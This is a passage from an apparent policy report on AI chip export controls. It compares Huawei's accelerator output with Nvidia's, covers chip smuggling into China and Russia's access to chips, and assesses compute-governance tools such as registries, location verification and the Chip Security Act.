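Other Chinese firms make accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of the AI computing power China produces, which would bring the national total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's. That total may be too low. According to figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), the research firm IDC counted 572,000 accelerators shipped in China by Huawei in the first half of 2026, 678,000 by Nvidia and about 758,000 by other suppliers. If all the other suppliers' chips were Chinese and as powerful as Huawei's, the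 national total would be around 2 million H100-equivalents, still only 9 per cent of Nvidia's.

Not all of Huawei's output is Chinese-made, either. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, despite the controls. It breaks down the 2026 total by the memory each chip uses:

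| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

If SMIC makes all the dies for the 950 series, about 990,000 of these accelerators will have both Chinese logic and Chinese memory. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they equal about 500,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Making them still depends on the imported machines in SMIC's factories.

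The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. SMIC's wafer supply is less of a constraint for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced lines could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else.

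The shortage shows in Huawei's prices and orders. The company recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

CXMT's expansion should ease the memory shortage by 2028, but by then each Ascend chip's weaker performance will matter more. In September 2026, Huawei announced a faster schedule, aiming for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for this schedule and still expects Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

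### What Nvidia may sell to China

Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips lawfully, which makes it harder to judge what the controls have achieved. After the first broad restrictions in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links between processors. Washington later banned those too. In January 2026 the Commerce Department allowed sales of the H200 under case-by-case licences. The government collected a 25 per cent tariff on these chips by routing them through the United States. The more advanced Blackwell chips, such as the B300, remained banned.

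A day after the January rule, Chinese customs officers were reportedly told to block H200s. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so two full allowances would equal nearly a quarter of Huawei's output for the year in computing power.

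The position changed again in November. On the 16th the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective after 90 days, requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the next day that the company would stop selling H200s in China. The US government had not withdrawn its approval for those sales.

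Since so few H200s had arrived by July, most of the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in IDC's count must have been other models. Nvidia was still the largest single supplier to the Chinese market, even though the controls were supposed to keep its best products out.

### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2023 that the controls had failed. They correctly predicted that several Chinese firms would train models better than GPT-4 in 2024 and that SMIC could expand its advanced production. They also expected a 5 nm process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre by 2025 or 2026, but SMIC has reached 113 million. They overestimated volume the most, calculating that 30,000 wafers a month could yield over 10 million dies the size of an H100's each year. Huawei made 800,000 accelerators in 2025, many with TSMC dies.

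Memory explains much of that miss. In 2023 the United States restricted neither HBM nor the equipment for making it, and the SemiAnalysis forecast assumed that the rules would not change, though Patel and colleagues wanted them much tighter. The later tightening counts against their verdict that the controls had failed, but it supports their view that the 2023 rules were too loose.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls limit quantity. Even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, it estimates Huawei's computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's that year and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 agree. But these are shares of a rapidly growing total, and Huawei's own output nearly doubled in a year. Its 880,000 H100-equivalents are about 78 times the 11,300 accelerators that can be traced to Russia.

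The quality of Chinese models is harder to reconcile with a tight cap. Chinese labs make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these are only some months behind the strongest American models. The Higher School of Economics estimates Russia's lag at three to five years. Yet the Chinese labs owe their position largely to Nvidia. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July 2026, but that Nvidia still led in training frontier models. The success of Chinese models is therefore evidence that enough foreign computing power reached the labs, by lawful purchase, rental or smuggling, but much weaker evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia.

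Jensen Huang of Nvidia blames the controls for creating his competitors. He told the Associated Press, in an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese rivals have since become "giants". Huang has a commercial interest in this argument. Mishel Kondi, an analyst at the security nonprofit C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that China's drive for self-sufficiency predated the controls, since Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 programme in 2015. Kondi also said that the controls had created "real challenges" for Chinese computing and that it was too early to call them a success or a failure.

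The H200 episode supports Kondi's point, because Beijing turned the chips away when Washington was willing to sell them. But the controls may have strengthened a policy that predated them. CSIS found that self-sufficiency became a top national security priority only after 2018, when the United States began restricting Chinese technology companies. Huawei chose to use TSMC until it lost access in 2020, and then became SMIC's most demanding customer. The controls probably sped up Chinese chipmaking while leaving China with less computing power than it could have bought. The speedup is hard to measure because no one knows how fast Chinese chipmaking would have advanced if China had kept its access to TSMC.

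Russia has gained little from China's progress. Huawei can't meet demand at home, which leaves few Ascend chips for buyers such as Sberbank. Chinese foundries are also wary of Russian orders because they fear US penalties. SMIC could lose access to American parts and service, and an order for a few thousand Elbrus chips would hardly make up for that.

| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main factories | Mikron, Angstrem | SMIC, Huawei's own plants |
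| Best node | 90 nm | 7 nm class, with about half the density of TSMC's 3 nm |
| Tools | Older imported machines that are hard to service | Modern imported DUV machines, no EUV; growing domestic suppliers |
| Home demand for accelerators | About $800 million in 2025 | About 2 million units in the first half of 2026 |
| Access to foreign AI chips | Parallel import and smuggling | Licensed H200s until Nvidia's halt in November 2026; rental abroad, soon subject to licences; smuggling |
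| AI models | Three to five years behind the leaders | Some months behind, trained largely on Nvidia chips |

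## Can enforcement hold, and what follows for compute governance?

Governments can enforce export controls fairly easily at the factory, because a foundry can refuse an order. Enforcement is harder after the sale, when a chipmaker has little control over who resells, moves or rents out its products. Nvidia's chief executive now accepts that smugglers are taking its accelerators into China. Proposals to govern AI through its hardware depend on knowing where the chips are, and much of the technology for tracking them is unfinished.

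### Why compute looks governable

Advanced chips are harder to copy than data, algorithms or trained models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the usual case for governing the chips. Governments can detect large training runs by the power they draw, keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and measure how much arithmetic a model took to train.

All of this is more practical because so few companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear one. Each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield adds that new generations of chips soon make a stockpile uncompetitive.

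The Elbrus episode supports two of these premises, that chip manufacture is concentrated and that it is slow to replace. One foundry stopped deliveries, no Russian factory could take over, and MCST went about four years without regular supply. This is an inference, and the compute governance literature doesn't base its argument on Elbrus.

The Elbrus episode doesn't test whether anyone can track chips after sale, because TSMC knew whose processors it was making and only had to stop shipping them. An Nvidia accelerator, by contrast, is a standard product that any owner can resell. Even a foundry can be deceived about its customer, as TSMC was when Huawei bought wafers through Sophgo.

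### How much reaches China

No one has a reliable count of the accelerators smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Ten thousand chips would hardly matter to China's AI industry, but 140,000 would be more than the 100,000 H100s in xAI's Memphis cluster that year.

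Criminal cases show that a single smuggling network can be large. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally transferring American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik, citing NBC News. At the $260,000 that Russian buyers paid per eight-chip server in 2024, $2.5 billion would buy about 77,000 accelerators, nearly seven times the number that can be traced to Russia. The real number may be much lower because newer servers cost more, and the charges are not convictions.

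Jensen Huang had long denied that smugglers were getting Nvidia's best chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export rules but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

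Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and Huang's relationship with one of its former executives. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

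The admission goes against Huang's commercial interest, so it is good evidence that smuggling happens, but he gave no figure for its scale. Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. By their count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). If Nvidia really doesn't know where its chips go, the US government can't find out from Nvidia's sales records.

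### When a leak is too small to matter

A smuggling route that supplies an army's drones may still be far too small for an AI lab, which needs tens of thousands of accelerators for a frontier training run. Belfield argues that this scale also means inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip, because random audits would probably find some missing if someone diverted enough for a frontier cluster.

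The arithmetic supports this. Suppose inspectors check one registered chip in every thousand, chosen at random, and always notice when a chip is missing. If smugglers have diverted *n* chips, the chance that the audit finds at least one missing is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

The chance of detection is 1 per cent for ten chips and above 99.99 per cent for 10,000. The audit would show that chips were missing, though possibly after the buyer had started using them.

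The argument is weaker for China than for Russia, because China's smuggled chips may already number in the hundreds of thousands. It also depends on the chips having to be in one place. Developers have begun to train models across distant sites that exchange results only occasionally. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was trained at sites that synchronised about every 38 minutes over ordinary internet connections. Its training took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/300 of the estimate for GPT-4, and Ansari thinks it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. Even if it can't, it could make small, scattered stocks of chips more useful.

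A state can also fine-tune an existing model, adapting it to a new task, instead of training one from scratch. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training. Russian developers can download a leading Chinese model and adapt it with far fewer accelerators than they already have. Chip controls do not stop this, though Russia would still need hardware to run the model for many users.

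### Renting chips in Kazakhstan

Remote access requires no smuggling, because the chips stay in a country that may lawfully own them. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, mentioned reports at the committee's hearing that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

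Kazakhstan could offer Russia something similar. The bank Freedom Holding has ordered Nvidia B300 servers as the start of a planned $2 billion AI centre. The bank's founder, Timur Turlov, was born in Russia but gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there.

A second project is much larger. Stan (2026), in *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*, reported that in June 2026 Kazakhstan signed agreements worth up to $10 billion with Firebird, a startup backed by Nvidia. Firebird has since obtained an export licence for 45,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, according to AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026), an automated news summary. Each processor performs more than twice as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so together they would equal roughly 100,000 H100s, about nine times the number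 of accelerators traced to Russia.

Reuters reported, in the article carried by AsiaOne, that a new decree allows Russian companies to use data centres abroad if the security services agree. On 26 November Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market and could count on "comprehensive assistance". Yandex already has a large business there.

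There is no public evidence that either company has trained a model on chips in Kazakhstan. Neither has said whether it will move any services abroad, and Tokayev didn't mention Nvidia hardware in his welcome. Sberbank has been under US blocking sanctions since April 2022, so a Kazakh operator that served it would risk penalties and the loss of its own chip supply. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres was aimed at Chinese customers.

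Renting chips leaves Washington with more influence than smuggling them does. The operator can close a customer's account at once, and the United States can refuse the operator's next chip order. But neither can take back a finished model, which the customer can copy home over the network.

### Inspectors, registries and reply times

The simplest remedy is to send more inspectors, who can count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and return without warning. This requires no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour, and inspectors learn little about what happens between visits.

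A registry would list each advanced chip under a unique number, and sellers would report every transfer, giving inspectors a record to check against. Belfield thinks this could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last registered owner would be responsible. That would deter a large cloud company more than the one-off sellers that Yle found supplying Russia.

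Location verification would let a chip report where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

If a chip that its owner says is in Singapore replies to a server there in 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of that server. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. It is probably much closer to Singapore than 1,500 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because congestion can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

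Kazakhstan would be a harder case because Astana is only a few hundred kilometres from the Russian border. A server in Astana can confirm that a chip is within 300 km only if the whole exchange, including the time the chip takes to sign its answer, lasts no more than 2 milliseconds.

Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari summarises, estimate that setting up and running such a system, with a few dozen servers around the world, would cost under $1 million over several years. The main weakness is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer in the chip's place. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a server in Kazakhstan rented to a Russian company would pass.

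### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year after enactment to do so.

The Act wouldn't necessarily produce location checks on every chip, because the department could choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" audits. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that periodic visits give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The bill neither requires nor rules out surprise inspections.

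The industry disagrees about whether chip-tracking technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Three security companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, have lobbied for the bill and acknowledge that they would profit from it.

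As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. Its supporters want to attach it, with two other chip bills, to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Scott backed adding the chip measures to it on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator as well as to export one.

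### What exists and what is still research

Ansari sorts 20 ways of governing hardware by how close they are to use. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Export controls; on-site inspection; cloud companies' usage records and their power to cut off customers |
| Needs engineering | Location checks by reply time; chip registries; identity checks on cloud customers |
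| Needs research | Counters inside a chip that record its total arithmetic; proof of how a developer trained a model; remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

The methods in the top two rows mostly help a government police its own companies or exports. A treaty limiting training runs would also require each party to check what the other's chips were computing, and the tools for that are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that counters and similar features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. A programme that began now would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034.

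Such features must also withstand an owner who tries to defeat them. The H100's security functions, which Nvidia designed to protect cloud customers from one another, don't protect the chip from someone with a laboratory. But physical attacks are slow, so even a state that can alter one chip can't easily do the same to 10,000. Ansari concludes that the hardware needn't be unbreakable if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find.

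### Imposed controls and agreed limits

Belfield concedes that controls give their targets a reason to smuggle chips and to build their own. He replied in 2024 that existing export controls already created these incentives, that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant", and that self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". The claim about diversion now looks weak. The one about self-sufficiency has held up better, since Huawei is still far behind Nvidia and depends on imported tools. Russia had the same incentive as China but has not produced an advanced accelerator.

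Falling computing needs are a more lasting problem. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate it falls 64-fold in four years, so a training run that once needed 8,000 H100s for three months would need only 125 for the same period. A fixed limit on training compute would soon fail to cover models as capable as those it was meant to restrict.

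*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. Because better algorithms would make a fixed limit on computing power outdated, experts would lower it whenever a new model matched an older one with less computing power. This keeps the limit relevant but brings smaller and smaller laboratories under it, until regulators are monitoring universities and ordinary businesses. Better algorithms weaken export controls less, because the controls aim to preserve a lead and the country with more chips also benefits from the algorithms.

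Enforcing a limit that rivals have both accepted is different from enforcing a control that one imposes on the other. China has no reason to help the United States find smuggled Nvidia chips. Under a treaty, both countries would have agreed to let inspectors in, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips on site and rerun samples of declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Either state might still cheat, and it would have far greater resources than a smuggling ring.

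Belfield proposes turning the controls into such an agreement. An international agency would set safety standards for AI, and member states would export advanced chips only to countries that met them. China could regain access by complying, an option the present controls don't offer. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin without China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's anger at the measures now before Congress.

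Countries friendly to the United States also have reason to hesitate about chips with remote off-switches. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and allied governments lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. Remote off-switches would extend that power to chips a country had already bought. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down their reactors from abroad.
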